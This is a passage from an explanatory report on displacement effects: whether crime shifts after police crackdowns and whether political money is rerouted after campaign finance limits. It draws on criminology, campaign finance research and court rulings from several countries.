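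The estimates are very uncertain. The 90% interval for the citywide change includes zero, so crime may not have risen at all. Reporting a displacement rate of 900% would also be a mistake, because the fall of 100 crimes in the denominator could be due to chance. The upper limit on the benefit is more dependable. The published version, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021), ruled out a total reduction in crime of more than 2%.

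The results differed by type of crime. In the 2019 version, property crime across the city rose by an estimated 990 offences and violent crime fell by an estimated 177. The fall in violent crime wasn't statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two changes was. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who sees a police officer still wants the money and steals somewhere else, whereas two men who would have fought outside a bar may not feel like fighting the next day.

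Medellín, Colombia's second city, had a similar experience. In a 2015 experiment, police gave extra patrols to 384 of 967 hot spots for six months. *Outcome Modeling in Design-Based Inference for Spatial Settings* (2026) re-analyses the experiment with newer methods. Blattman and colleagues describe the original results as showing small direct effects and no evidence of diffusion, but as too uncertain to rule out displacement.

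Even after these experiments, the earlier reviews give good reason to doubt that most crime moves to the next street. But Blattman and colleagues argue that even the earlier studies, taken together, are compatible with substantial displacement. The reviews are weakest on displacement that spreads thinly over a wide area, which is a serious possibility for property crime.

### Why offenders often don't move

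Moving elsewhere takes effort and knowledge. When the criminologists Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars for a book published in 1984, only 43% said they would look for another target if something stopped them. A burglar knows the streets near his home and the places he passes every day, including who is usually out and how to get away. Further afield he has to learn this again, and he could be caught while he does.

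The next street may also be a poor substitute. Drug dealers need customers who know where to find them, and another dealer may already control a good corner. A man arrested in Jersey City told the researchers, "You can't deal in areas you aren't living in; it ain't your turf." Only three of the prostitutes interviewed and six of the 51 people arrested in the drug area, about one in ten of each group, said they had moved.

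That proportion is probably too low, because the researchers interviewed people arrested in the target areas, and anyone who had successfully moved away was less likely to be among them. The observers' counts in the surrounding rings don't have this problem, but they don't cover the rest of the city.

The interviews also help explain why crime fell in the rings. Offenders didn't know where the operation ended or how long it would last, so some stayed away from blocks that had no extra police. Others had worked on both sides of the boundary before the police took them off the streets.

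Changes of method were more common than changes of place. Some prostitutes began arranging to meet clients in advance so they wouldn't have to wait on the street. Weisburd and colleagues think this probably still reduced the total amount of prostitution, and residents may have been happier with it. But observers on the street would have counted every transaction that moved indoors as one the police had prevented.

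### Traffickers, terrorists and drunk drivers

Unlike street dealers, who have little money and few alternatives, a drug-trafficking organisation has a great deal of money, people whose job is to find new routes, and a shipment that has to reach the United States.

Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, studied what happened when Mexican towns elected mayors from the PAN, the conservative party that led the crackdown on trafficking. Such towns might differ from others, so Dell compared towns where the PAN had barely won with towns where it had barely lost, since the winner of a very close election is almost a matter of luck. Drug-related violence rose substantially after narrow PAN victories, apparently because the crackdowns weakened the local traffickers and rivals tried to take their territory.

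To find out where the drugs went, Dell modelled trafficking routes through Mexico's road network to the American border. If a crackdown makes one town harder to pass through, the model predicts the next-best route. Its predictions were accurate, and violence increased along the alternative routes. Dell's results show that both traffic and violence were displaced, but they don't measure what share of the drugs still got through.

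Terrorists can change their method as well as their location. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examined attacks before and after airports installed metal detectors in 1973. Hijackings fell, but assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking rose. The number of attacks is a poor guide to whether the detectors reduced harm, because a hijacked plane may hold 200 people while an assassin may have one target.

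CREST describes a case in which the offenders changed. Tighter security at the port of Rotterdam made insiders more valuable to cocaine traffickers, and port employees became involved by bypassing checks or handing over information and access cards.

Organised groups don't always find another way when one is blocked, and gangs are an example. In focused deterrence, police and community workers warn members of violent groups that further violence will bring a swift response, and they offer help to those who want to stop. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, a review of studies up to October 2015, found no significant displacement to surrounding areas in any of them, although none was a randomised trial. CREST also mentions an outreach programme after which shootings fell among gangs the programme hadn't targeted.

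People can also get round a restriction without an organisation. Blattman and colleagues cite an experiment in India in which police set up checkpoints for drunk drivers, and the drivers took other roads. The drivers had no money or planning staff behind them, but they needed to get home and knew another route.

So displacement seems to depend mostly on whether the motive outlasts the restriction and whether a good alternative is close at hand. Organisation and money make alternatives easier to use, because a group can pay people to search for them and can afford to switch. A large company with a case before a regulator resembles the traffickers in both respects, so the reassuring averages from street crime are a poor guide to what it will do. The company may still decide that the alternatives are not worth pursuing, though it is harder for traffickers to give up when a shipment of cocaine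 is already on the road.

### What a buffer can miss

A ring around one of Dell's towns would have missed traffic that switched to a distant road. Dell knew where to look because the model included the traffickers' destination and the roads that led there. Most crime studies have no comparable model. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025), a study of police crackdowns in the Brazilian city of Fortaleza, notes that research usually covers small interventions and only their immediate surroundings.

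A bigger buffer is only a partial solution. In the invented example, 18 extra crimes were already hard to distinguish from chance when the researchers expected 90. In a buffer where they expected 2,000, the same 18 crimes would be an increase of less than 1%, while chance alone could easily move the count by 45.

Researchers have also mostly looked for displacement by place. Guerette and Bowers found that evaluators checked for changes in timing in only 5% of tests, but found them in 36% of those. They checked for changes of target in 14% of tests and found them in 33% of those. When they checked for displacement by place, they found it in 23% of tests. These figures suggest that studies that look only at place miss a good deal of displacement. They don't prove that offenders are more likely to change their hours than their location, because evaluators may have checked timing mainly where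 they already suspected a change.

Some adaptations take time to appear. Kate Bowers and two colleagues found in 2004 that burglars began using front entrances more often some time after a scheme had put gates on the alleys behind houses. Overall, burglary still fell substantially. Most evaluations follow crime for less than two years, so they may stop before offenders have found the best alternative.

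Researchers can avoid some of these problems by tracking the same offenders instead of the same streets. They could compare where known burglars committed offences before, during and after an operation, however far away they went. But police records link burglars only to solved crimes, so this method may miss the burglars who adapt best.

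## Tracing political money after contribution limits

Lawyers and political scientists have a bolder theory of displacement than criminologists do, but weaker methods for testing it. In *The Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Reform*, Issacharoff and Karlan (1999) gave the best-known statement of this hydraulic theory: political money, like water, "has to go somewhere". People spend money on politics because they care about the outcome and think that spending helps, and a contribution limit changes neither. So the more reformers believe that money sways elections, the more rerouting they should expect.

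Issacharoff and Karlan also called their theory hydraulic because political money, like water, is part of an ecosystem, and its effects depend on where it ends up. A candidate has to take positions on dozens of issues and win over a majority, and a party has to hold a coalition together. A group that runs its own advertisements can campaign on one issue without standing for election. If a limit pushes $1 million from a party to such a group, the total stays the same but politics becomes less accountable, so *h* in the earlier model is above one.

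Each new limit on political money can be expected to move it one step further from candidates. If the law limits gifts to candidates, donors can give to parties, and if it limits gifts to parties, they can give to independent groups. If it also restricts those groups' advertisements, rich people can buy newspapers and publish their views as editorials, which the First Amendment protects.

Their evidence was mostly individual cases. Independent spending in Wisconsin rose sharply after contribution limits took effect in 1994. Russ Feingold, a Wisconsin senator who campaigned for finance reform, voluntarily limited his own fundraising in 1998. When he began to fall in the polls, the national Democratic Party and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, ran advertisements for him, and he won.

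Minnesota's 1998 election for governor didn't fit the theory that limits push political money into independent spending. The state had strict spending limits and publicly funded debates, and independent groups stayed out of the race. Jesse Ventura, a former professional wrestler from a minor party, won. Issacharoff and Karlan thought well-funded groups would learn from this to spend independently in future elections.

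Issacharoff and Karlan also acknowledged that donors are reluctant to spend independently. An outside group's advertisement can annoy the candidate it supports, who loses control of the campaign's message, and it will certainly annoy the opponent. Many donors hedge by giving to both sides, which is hard to do with an attack advertisement. Issacharoff and Karlan thought donors would overcome this reluctance, but it does make switching from contributions to independent spending harder.

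### From the 1974 limits to super PACs

After the Watergate scandal, Congress passed a 1974 law limiting both what people could give to campaigns and what campaigns could spend. An individual could give a candidate up to $1,000 per election, and a PAC could give up to $5,000. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the contribution limits, because a large contribution can be a bribe, but struck down the spending limits as a violation of free speech.

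Candidates could now spend as much as they liked but had to raise it in small amounts. Issacharoff and Karlan compared them to a starving man who can visit a buffet as often as he wants but has to eat with a thimble-sized spoon. A candidate who might have raised $1 million from ten donors now needed a thousand donors. One congressman said fundraising took up 80% of his time. The limits therefore took time away from legislators' other work, an effect that doesn't show up in totals of political money.

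The next channel was soft money, which fell outside the limits. It consisted of gifts to parties for purposes such as voter registration, and companies and unions could give it directly. According to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the law, the national parties raised $86 million in soft money in 1992, $262 million in 1996 and $495 million in 2000. The channel therefore became large two decades after the limits, long after most evaluations would have ended.

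In 2002, Congress banned national parties from raising soft money. Donors could still give unlimited amounts to 527 groups, named after a section of the tax code. These groups could run political advertisements as long as they didn't explicitly tell people how to vote. The Campaign Finance Institute, a research group, found that 527 groups active in federal elections raised about $150 million in 2002 and more than $400 million in 2004. If the ban caused all of that growth, 527 groups replaced about half of the lost soft money.

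That estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Some of the growth would have happened anyway, because 2004 was a bitterly fought presidential election. The same law increased the limits on ordinary gifts, and the parties collected more in limited gifts in 2004 than they had previously collected in limited and unlimited gifts together. Anyone who counted that money too could conclude that the ban hadn't reduced party funds.

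The donors changed, however. La Raja and Schaffner (2015), in *Campaign Finance and Political Polarization*, point out that businesses gave soft money to the parties before the ban but did not later give similar amounts to independent groups. One reason was the risk of a public backlash. In 2010, the retailer Target gave $100,000 to a business group supporting a candidate for governor of Minnesota who opposed same-sex marriage. Civil rights organisations called for a boycott, and Target apologised to its employees.

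Two court decisions in 2010 opened another channel. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court allowed companies and unions to spend unlimited amounts on elections if they acted independently of candidates. In *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, an appeals court struck down limits on donations to groups that only spend independently, which became known as super PACs. OpenSecrets, which compiles campaign finance records, puts super PAC spending at $63 million in 2010, $609 million in 2012 and about $2.7 billion in 2024.

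The hydraulic theory explains only part of this growth. La Raja and Schaffner argue that super PACs arose partly because the 2002 law had forced money out of the parties. But the soft money the parties raised in 2002 was worth less than $900 million in 2024 dollars, and super PACs spent about three times that in 2024. Most of their money must have come from somewhere else, such as donors who had grown richer or who had never had such a convenient way to spend it.

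Companies have also become less cautious since Target's apology. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, counted $646 million in corporate spending on the 2026 federal elections in reports covering the period up to June, compared with $461 million for the whole 2024 cycle. Cryptocurrency, online betting and big technology companies led the increase. Those industries had a lot to gain from new laws, and a company that sells to traders or gamblers may worry less about a boycott than a department store.

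Some of the money is also harder to trace than soft money was. Super PACs must name their donors, but a donor can be a non-profit group that keeps its own donors secret. Issue One's *Top super PACs raise nearly $200 million and counting from secret donors* (2026) found that the four main super PACs in congressional elections took $197.7 million from affiliated groups of this kind between January 2025 and June 2026. Issacharoff and Karlan feared this loss of accountability, although the court decisions did at least as much as the limits to cause it.

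### What the courts allow legislatures to limit

The Supreme Court now allows limits on political money only to prevent corruption or its appearance. It defines corruption as a gift in exchange for an official act, so a legislature can't limit spending to keep rich people from having too much influence. This rule determines which channels a law can close.

| Channel | Can the law cap it? | Main ruling |
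| --- | --- | --- |
| Gifts to a candidate | Yes | *Buckley* (1976) |
| Gifts to a party | Yes | *McConnell v. FEC* (2003), on the soft-money ban |
| One donor's total gifts to all candidates and parties | No | *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014) |
| A candidate's own spending | No | *Buckley* |
| Independent spending by individuals | No | *Buckley* |
| Independent spending by companies and unions | No | *Citizens United* (2010) |
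| Gifts to super PACs | No, according to lower courts | *SpeechNow.org* (2010) |
| A party's spending in coordination with its candidates | No, since June 2026 | *NRSC v. FEC* |
| A super PAC's spending in coordination with a candidate | Yes | *Buckley* |

Maine tried to close the super PAC channel. In November 2024 about three-quarters of its voters approved a $5,000 cap on gifts to these groups. Supporters argued that a donor could promise a super PAC $1 million in return for a politician's favour, so the gift could be corrupt even if the super PAC spent the money independently. In July 2025 a federal judge struck down the cap, reasoning much as the appeals court had in *SpeechNow.org* that if independent spending can't corrupt a politician, the gifts that pay for it can't either. Supporters appealed, hoping the Supreme Court would eventually consider the question.

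American legislatures can restrict money on its way to candidates and parties, but must leave open the channels that bypass them. They can require disclosure for both routes, so rerouted money may at least remain visible if the rules also cover the donors behind non-profit groups.

### Companies that reach the limit

Companies can also lobby, and lobbying has no spending cap. *Spillovers from Regulating Corporate Campaign Contributions* (Fremeth, Richter and Schaufele, 2018) tested whether large American companies lobby more when they reach the limit on contributions. A company's PAC collects money from employees, managers and shareholders, and can give a candidate up to $5,000 each for the primary and general elections, or $10,000 per two-year cycle. The company pays its lobbyists from its own funds.

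Fremeth and colleagues first looked at personal gifts by chief executives. Within each company and election cycle, they compared candidates who had received the maximum from the company's PAC with candidates who had received less. Chief executives gave about $60 more to a candidate who had received just under the limit, and about $124 more to one who had received the limit, than to a candidate who had received nothing from the PAC.

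Lobbying records don't show which politician a company lobbied, so the second comparison was between whole companies, from 2000 to 2008. The researchers classed a company as constrained in a given cycle if its PAC gave the maximum to at least one candidate. They adjusted for lasting differences between companies and for anything that affected a whole industry in that cycle. Constrained companies spent $549,000 more on lobbying per cycle, with a 95% interval of about $110,000 to $990,000.

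Fremeth and colleagues used another method to reach the higher figure of $1.6 million. They plotted each company's lobbying spending against its PAC's largest gift and looked for a sudden jump in spending at the $10,000 limit. Companies whose largest gift was between $8,000 and $9,000 spent slightly less than $1 million on lobbying, and those at the limit spent far more. The $1.6 million is the size of the jump with all the adjustments included.

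Most of this is probably not blocked money. The lower estimate, $549,000, is 55 times the $10,000 limit. Even a PAC that had reached the limit with 20 candidates would have to want to give each of them about $27,000 more to account for that amount, and the average gift was only $2,267. The blocked money would also have to roughly equal what the average company with a PAC gave to all candidates together in the 2008 cycle, which was about $544,000.

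The PAC's money and the lobbying money also come from different sources. A PAC that can't give a senator another $5,000 can give the money to someone else, but the company doesn't get an extra $5,000 for lobbyists. The limit could still increase lobbying if the company decided it needed another way to reach the senator. But a company willing to spend half a million dollars to replace a $5,000 gift must already have been close to hiring the lobbyists.

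A more likely explanation is that companies both donate and lobby more when they have more at stake. Suppose a drug company learns that a Senate committee will investigate its prices. It gives the committee's chair the maximum contribution and doubles its lobbying, but it would have doubled its lobbying even if contributions had no limit. Adjusting for the industry wouldn't remove this effect, because the investigation concerns one company. Fremeth and colleagues found that reaching the limit had no clear link with research spending, advertising, dividends or acquisitions. That makes some kinds of error less likely, but it doesn't count much against this explanation, because an investigation might not change those activities either.

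The jump at $10,000 could appear even if the limit had no effect on lobbying. Suppose every company spends $100 on lobbying for each dollar of the largest gift it would like to make. A company that wants to give $9,500 spends $950,000. Three others want to give $10,000, $30,000 and $50,000, so they spend $1 million, $3 million and $5 million. Under the limit, all three give $10,000. Their lobbying averages $3 million, so a graph would show a large jump at the limit even though the limit changed nobody's lobbying. The extra gifts by chief executives could have the same explanation, since the candidates at the limit include those the company values most.

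Fremeth and colleagues say that their results are partial correlations, because the limit never changed during the period they studied. They also examined the soft-money ban, after which lobbying by companies at the limit rose by $539,000 more than lobbying by other companies with active PACs. Lobbying by those other companies, in turn, rose by $529,000 more than lobbying by companies whose PACs gave nothing. Some of the old soft money may have gone to lobbyists, or politically active companies may have been expanding their lobbying anyway. With data from only one cycle before the ban, the researchers can't separate the two explanations.

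The $549,000 therefore shouldn't be the numerator of a displacement rate, because it shows that companies lobby more in the cycles when they give the most. The working paper that found almost no change in lobbying after corporate campaign spending became legal is better evidence on whether companies substitute one channel for the other, though it too has limits.

### States that limit parties

La Raja and Schaffner tested the other half of the hydraulic theory, the claim that limits move power from parties to less accountable groups. American states have very different rules. In 1990, one in five limited what a party could give its candidates, and by 2010 half did. La Raja and Schaffner collected records of independent spending between 2006 and 2012 in 20 states with fairly good disclosure.

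In the states that limited parties, groups devoted to an issue or ideology spent just over 6 cents independently for every dollar that all donors contributed to state legislative campaigns. The Democratic Party spent about 4 cents, the Republican Party 3.5 cents, and unions and businesses about 2 cents each. In states without party limits, all these amounts were very small.

Independent spending came to about 17 or 18 cents per dollar in total. More than two-fifths of this came from the parties, which can set up separate units that spend without consulting their candidates. So the parties still controlled some of the money that the limits diverted, but they could no longer plan a campaign with their candidates.

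The comparison is suggestive, but only three of the states compared had no limits on parties. California and Ohio limited gifts to parties and still had little independent spending relative to contributions. Arizona, Maine and Minnesota had a lot, but they also gave public money to candidates who agreed to cap their spending, and outside groups may have been responding to that cap. Some states don't require groups to report advertisements that criticise a candidate without telling people how to vote. A study that followed states before and after they limited parties would be more convincing.

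La Raja and Schaffner advise building "canals, not dams". They think laws change where political money goes much more than they change the total, and cite research that found campaign spending growing roughly in line with the economy. If they are right, legislators should decide which organisation they most want to have the money. La Raja and Schaffner choose parties, and recommend raising or removing the limits on what parties can receive and spend.

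They prefer parties to individual donors and issue groups, who favour candidates with more extreme views. A party mainly wants to win seats, so it spends its money in close races, where moderate candidates tend to do well. They also report that legislatures are less polarised where parties can spend freely. But they concede that a party able to take very large gifts creates more opportunities for corruption, and that a law may reduce corruption or polarisation but not necessarily both.

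An open channel for political money also needs donors who want to use it. Donations to parties were 57% higher on average when states let parties receive unlimited gifts while limiting gifts to candidates, so that figure reflects a restricted channel as well as an open one. Even under such rules, some donors avoid a party because they find it too moderate. A major donor to the Minnesota Republican Party stopped giving because its leaders wouldn't take an uncompromising position on union rules and other issues, and he gave to a more conservative group instead.

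### Caps that attract new groups

Limits can also bring in people who previously spent nothing. *Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation* (Drazen, Limão and Stratmann, 2004) treats a contribution as the price an interest group pays for a favour. A cap strengthens the group's bargaining position because the group can truthfully tell the politician that the law doesn't let it pay more.

Suppose a subsidy is worth $100,000 to a group of farmers, and a politician would demand $60,000 in contributions for it. The farmers would gain $40,000, but organising would cost them $50,000, so they don't organise. Now the state caps contributions at $20,000, and the politician offers a smaller subsidy worth $75,000. The farmers would gain $55,000, so they organise. If the cap were $500, the politician would offer them almost nothing and they wouldn't organise.

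Drazen and colleagues compared American states that introduced caps on PAC contributions between 1986 and 2000 with states that didn't. The caps increased the number of PACs by about 7% to 8% on average, though very strict caps reduced it. They argue that the increase didn't come from existing groups splitting in two to get round the cap.

The new groups had no blocked money to move, so this isn't rerouting in the usual sense. It is a separate way that a mild cap can achieve less than its supporters hoped, and a displacement rate calculated from the original donors' accounts would not include it. However, the number of PACs doesn't measure money or influence. If there were 8 per cent more groups but each gave half as much, politicians would still receive far less money.

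### What happened when the Supreme Court removed a limit

If limits on parties push money into super PACs, removing a limit should bring some of it back. The Supreme Court provided a test on 30 June 2026 in *NRSC v. FEC*, a case brought by Republican party committees and two Republican politicians, including JD Vance. Parties could already spend unlimited amounts independently of their candidates, but the law capped what they spent in coordination with a candidate, for example on a television advertisement that the campaign had helped to write. The cap depended on the office and the size of the electorate.

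The Supreme Court struck down the caps on what parties could spend in coordination with their candidates by six votes to three. Defenders of the caps argued that without them, a donor could get round the limit on gifts to a candidate by giving a much larger sum to the party, which would spend it as the candidate wished. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Court decided that other rules were enough to prevent this. Gifts to candidates are still limited, a gift to a party counts towards that limit if the donor directs it to a particular candidate, and parties must publish what they receive and spend.

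Greenwood (2026), in *What SCOTUS's Campaign Finance Ruling Means for Parties*, thought most political spending could move from super PACs to parties. Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (2026), in *NRSC v. FEC*, agreed that parties might become more appealing to donors but expected super PACs to remain popular.

Both parties quickly exceeded the old caps, Republican committees by more than $48 million and Democratic committees by just under $4 million, according to a September Reuters report quoted in *Republican Coordinated Campaign Spending Surges* (Goddard, 2026). Republicans had more to gain because Democratic candidates had raised far more from small donors online, while Republicans could rely on wealthy people who write six-figure cheques to the party. Candidates also pay less than parties for the same advertising slot.

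This price difference means that influence can grow even if spending doesn't. Suppose an advertising slot costs a candidate $1,000 and a party $2,000. A party that moves $10 million from independent advertisements to joint ones that qualify for the candidate's rate can buy twice as many slots. Some of the $48 million may have been party money shifted in this way, without any donor moving from a super PAC to the party.

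Figures for the whole election show no fall in outside spending. *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026) reports data from AdImpact, which tracks political advertising. Republican candidate and coordinated advertising rose about 40% from 2024, to $2.26 billion. Republican issue groups spent another $3.25 billion, bringing the party's total to $5.51 billion, up 27%.

Those percentages imply that Republican issue groups spent about $2.7 billion in 2024, so their spending grew by roughly a fifth. Their share of Republican advertising still fell from about 63% to 59%, because spending by candidates and parties grew faster. Outside spending also remained large in congressional races. Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) counted $3.69 billion from outside groups in FEC filings, more than the $3.33 billion that candidates raised.

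These totals don't rule out that some money moved from super PACs to parties. The $48 million is 1.5% of what Republican issue groups spent on advertising, so even if all of it had come from them, the loss would have been too small to notice next to their growth. The AdImpact figures also include state elections, which the ruling didn't affect, and 2024 had a presidential race. The Court ruled only four months before the election, when many donors had already made their plans.

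The Supreme Court's ruling on coordination gave the biggest donors little room to shift money to the parties. Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination* explains that the ruling let parties use their money differently but didn't change how much people could give them. A billionaire with $20 million to spend on an election still has to give most of it to a super PAC or another outside group.

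The law firm Covington (2026) thinks courts might strike down the limits on contributions to parties next. That would be a much better test of the hydraulic theory, because the largest donors could then choose freely between a party and a super PAC. If they gave to parties, that would suggest the limits had been keeping them away. If they stayed with super PACs, the party channel La Raja and Schaffner describe would be open, but the donors with the strongest views would still be bypassing it.

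## Checking whether limits reduce what money buys

A donor who moves all her money to another channel may still get less for it, as the property developer did when she had to rely on lobbyists. Total political spending can't show this, so some researchers measure the things donors hope to get from politics, such as public contracts, sympathetic politicians and favourable laws.

Contracts are the easiest of these to study. A contract to repair a road goes to one company, whereas a new law may benefit thousands, and nobody can be sure which of them a politician had in mind. If the road company's owner gave money to the mayor, a researcher can match the two records. Studying contracts also takes rerouting into account, because if a limit on contributions only led the owner to win the mayor over in some other way, he would still get the contract.

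### Contracts for donors

In Colombia, how much a candidate for mayor can raise depends on the number of registered voters. In 2011 the limit was 58 million pesos (about $17,000) in municipalities with just under 25,000 voters and 110 million pesos (about $32,000) in those with just over 25,000. A town with 24,900 voters is much like a town with 25,100, so if donors receive sharply more contracts just above the cutoff, the higher limit is probably the reason. *Do Campaign Contribution Limits Curb the Influence of Money in Politics?* (Gulzar, Rueda and Ruiz, 2020) used this cutoff to compare strict limits with loose ones.

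Where the limit was looser, each donor to the winning candidate got about 3.4 more contracts from the municipality, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 6. Mayors didn't award more contracts overall, so other firms presumably got fewer. Donors' contracts were also 7.4 percentage points more likely to run over budget.

The extra campaign money came from the biggest donors. With a looser limit, the share of campaign revenue from each of the top two donors was 13 percentage points higher, while the others gave about the same as before. Gulzar and colleagues think a mayor feels more obliged to someone who paid for a large part of the campaign. In Amalfi, one donor gave $3,000, or 22% of the mayor's campaign revenue. The donor later signed 86 contracts with the municipality, together worth more than half a million dollars, and only five of them went through competitive tender.

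The main weakness is that the records include only donors the campaigns reported. If a strict limit led the most favoured donors to give secretly, they and their contracts would be missing from the data, and the limit would look more effective than it was. Gulzar and colleagues checked for this and found no sign of it, but secret gifts are hard to rule out. The sample is also small, with only 78 municipalities in the comparison of average donations.

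In January 2012, Lithuania went further and banned all company donations. *Political Contributions and Public Procurement* (Baltrunaite, 2017) compared firms that had donated with firms that hadn't, using almost 600,000 bids for government contracts between 2008 and 2013. Donors won more often than similar firms before the ban. Afterward, their chance of winning a contract fell by 4.8 percentage points relative to other firms, closing the gap.

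Lithuanian officials usually had to choose the lowest sealed bid, but they could still help a donor by telling it what its rivals had offered. Suppose a firm can do a job for €75,000 and, without a tip, might bid €80,000 to be safe. If it learns that its only rival has bid €100,000, it can bid €99,000, win, and keep a much larger profit. After the ban, former donors' bids fell by about 24% relative to other firms' bids, and these firms won by a narrow margin less often, as one would expect if the tips had stopped.

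Baltrunaite estimates that company donations had been raising the cost of public contracts by almost 1% of GDP. Public purchases were about 14% of GDP and former donors won 29% of the contracts, so a 24% fall in their prices comes to just under 1% of GDP. The estimate is rough because it assumes that donors' contracts were of average value and that all their prices fell by the same percentage.

Parliament passed the law on 6 December 2011, giving companies a few weeks' warning. Parties received 158 more donations before the end of the month. Firms that donated for the first time in this rush don't seem to have gained any advantage from it.

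The same law halved the limit on individual gifts, to about €6,400, and introduced state funding, which made up 66% of the largest parties' income in 2012. Baltrunaite's estimate therefore measures the effect of the whole law, and parties that rely on state funding may do fewer favours for donors even if donations are legal. Some firms could also have lost political allies in the October 2012 parliamentary election, but donors' chances had already fallen by 2.8 points before it.

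Bribes could have replaced the donations. Baltrunaite points out that the share of Lithuanians who said they had paid a bribe fell from 34% in 2010 to 26% in 2012, but a survey of the general public is weak evidence about payments from companies to parties. The bids are better evidence, since a firm still paying for tips would have had no reason to cut its prices.

### Owners who give in their own name

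Brazil's Supreme Court banned company donations in September 2015, after investigators found that construction companies had been funding politicians in return for contracts with the state oil company. But individuals could still give up to 10% of their annual income, so a rich company owner could donate a lot of money.

In a preliminary draft, *Campaign money for nothing?*, Cavgias and Granella (2021) checked whether owners and board members donated in place of their companies. Among firms that had made large donations, the share with an owner or board member who made a large personal gift in a federal election rose from 9.5% to 15.1% after the ban, while among other firms it hardly changed, from 1.3% to 1.5%. Some company money was apparently rerouted through personal gifts, but the draft counts firms rather than reais, so it doesn't show what share of the money was rerouted.

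Before the ban, donor firms won 20% to 25% more federal tenders than other firms. The ban reduced that lead by only 2 to 11 percentage points, depending on how Cavgias and Granella adjusted for differences between the firms. They suspect that personal gifts preserved the rest of the lead.

Large gifts from owners and board members can't be the whole explanation, because about 85% of the large donor firms had no owner or board member who made one after the ban. Some of the lead may never have come from donations, since firms that donate may also be larger or better at bidding. The ban also coincided with a recession and a major corruption investigation, which may have hurt donor firms more than others and could explain part of the fall.

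Owners and executives can still donate in Lithuania too, though much less. LRT's *Lithuanian defence minister received campaign funds from arms firms* (2025) reported that a shareholder in one defence company had given the minister's campaign €5,000 and the chief executive of another €4,000. The shareholder's company was later one of 12 competing for a contract to make mines. The donations show that a ban on company money doesn't remove every financial link between a company and a politician, though gifts of this size don't prove that anyone received a favour.

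### Gifts to charity

A company can also please a politician by giving to a charity in her district. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) found that when a member of Congress joined a committee that mattered to a large American company, the company's foundation tended to give more to charities in that member's district, much as its PAC gave more to the member. The paper estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving was politically motivated, an amount more than twice what the companies' PACs gave. Voters are unlikely to notice these donations, which taxpayers subsidise.

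Cavgias and Granella cite this research as evidence that American companies, which have been banned from donating directly to federal candidates since 1907, use less regulated channels. But no limit changed in the study, and companies may give more of everything when they have more at stake, as with lobbying. So anyone who evaluates a ban on donations should check charitable gifts, but can't assume they were made with the money the ban blocked.

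### The Canadian comparison

Canada and the United States both restricted political money in the early 2000s. If the hydraulic theory held everywhere, interest groups in both countries would have switched to other channels of influence. Robert Boatright compared them in *Interest Groups and Campaign Finance Reform in the United States and Canada* (2011). He concluded that American groups stayed influential by mobilising voters and individual donors, while Canadian groups largely withdrew from election campaigns.

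One likely reason is that Canada also capped what outside groups could spend on election advertising, and its Supreme Court upheld the cap in 2004. A Canadian company that could no longer give to a party couldn't put the same money into election advertisements, while an American donor could give it to a 527 group. But the two countries differ in many other ways, so comparing only these two can't isolate the effect of the cap. A group that stops spending on election campaigns may also keep its influence by lobbying ministers.

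### Who runs and who wins

Limits on what candidates spend work differently from limits on donors. They are meant to stop rich or well-connected candidates from drowning out the rest, so the natural outcomes to measure are who runs and who wins.

Brazil introduced campaign spending limits for its 2016 mayoral elections. Each municipality's cap was R$100,000 or 70% of the most that any candidate there had spent in 2012, whichever was higher. The government then adjusted the two kinds of cap for inflation over different periods, which accidentally created a gap between them. The cap was about R$108,000 where the biggest spender in 2012 had spent slightly less than R$143,000, and about R$134,000 where the biggest spender had spent slightly more.

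*Money and Politics* (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2017) compared municipalities on either side of this gap. The stricter cap attracted 9% more candidates, or roughly one extra candidate in every four races, and the average candidate was 40% less wealthy. Re-election rates were 11 percentage points lower. Incumbents usually raise money more easily, so a cap restricts them more than it restricts their challengers.

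However, the published version of *Money and Politics* (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2022) found no significant short-run improvement in education or health services, despite better competition. The estimates also apply only to municipalities near the gap, and a much stricter or looser cap might have different effects.

Britain has limited candidates' spending since 1883. Fouirnaies (2016), in *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Electoral Competition?*, collected the spending reports of more than 58,000 parliamentary candidates from 1885 to 2010. The limit depends on the number of voters and on whether a constituency is a county (usually rural) or a borough (usually urban). Several reforms changed the limits for counties and boroughs by different amounts, so he could compare how elections changed in the two types of constituency.

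For every £100,000 that Parliament added to the limit, in 2018 prices, 0.3 fewer candidates ran, and incumbents' share of money and votes rose by about 10 to 15 percentage points. The average limit was only £38,000, so £100,000 is a very large increase. An increase of £10,000 would imply a tenth of these effects. The main weakness is that rural and urban politics may have diverged for other reasons around the time of a reform.

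A small change in the limit might matter less today. According to figures published by CEPR, a network of economists, British candidates spent on average 75% of the legal maximum between 1885 and 1911, but only about a third of it in recent years. A candidate spending that far below the limit has no reason to change her campaign when it goes up.

Countries often introduce spending limits together with public funding for campaigns, so the effects of one can be mistaken for the effects of the other. In *Spending Limits, Public Funding, and Election Outcomes*, Broberg, Pons and Tricaud (2022) studied French local elections in which both applied and incumbents did worse. They attributed this to the state's reimbursement of campaign expenses, not to the spending limits.

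In 1976, the US Supreme Court's *Buckley* decision struck down spending limits for state elections in 26 states, so researchers can study what happened when the limits disappeared. The Court reasoned that campaign money mostly reflects how much support a candidate already has. If so, removing the limits should not have changed who won.

Harvey (2019), in *Is Campaign Spending a Cause or an Effect?*, compared these states with those that had no limits before the decision. Afterwards, Republicans' share of the vote rose by about 3 points more in the affected states, in elections for both governor and state legislatures. Republicans were also 8 points more likely to contest a legislative seat.

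The two groups of states were already trending differently before the decision, which makes the comparison less reliable. When Harvey compared only places with similar past results, the effect on votes shrank to about 1 point in legislative elections but grew to about 5 points in elections for governor. She also checked congressional elections in states that weren't holding state elections at the same time, and found no rise in the Republican vote. That supports her explanation, though there were only five such states.

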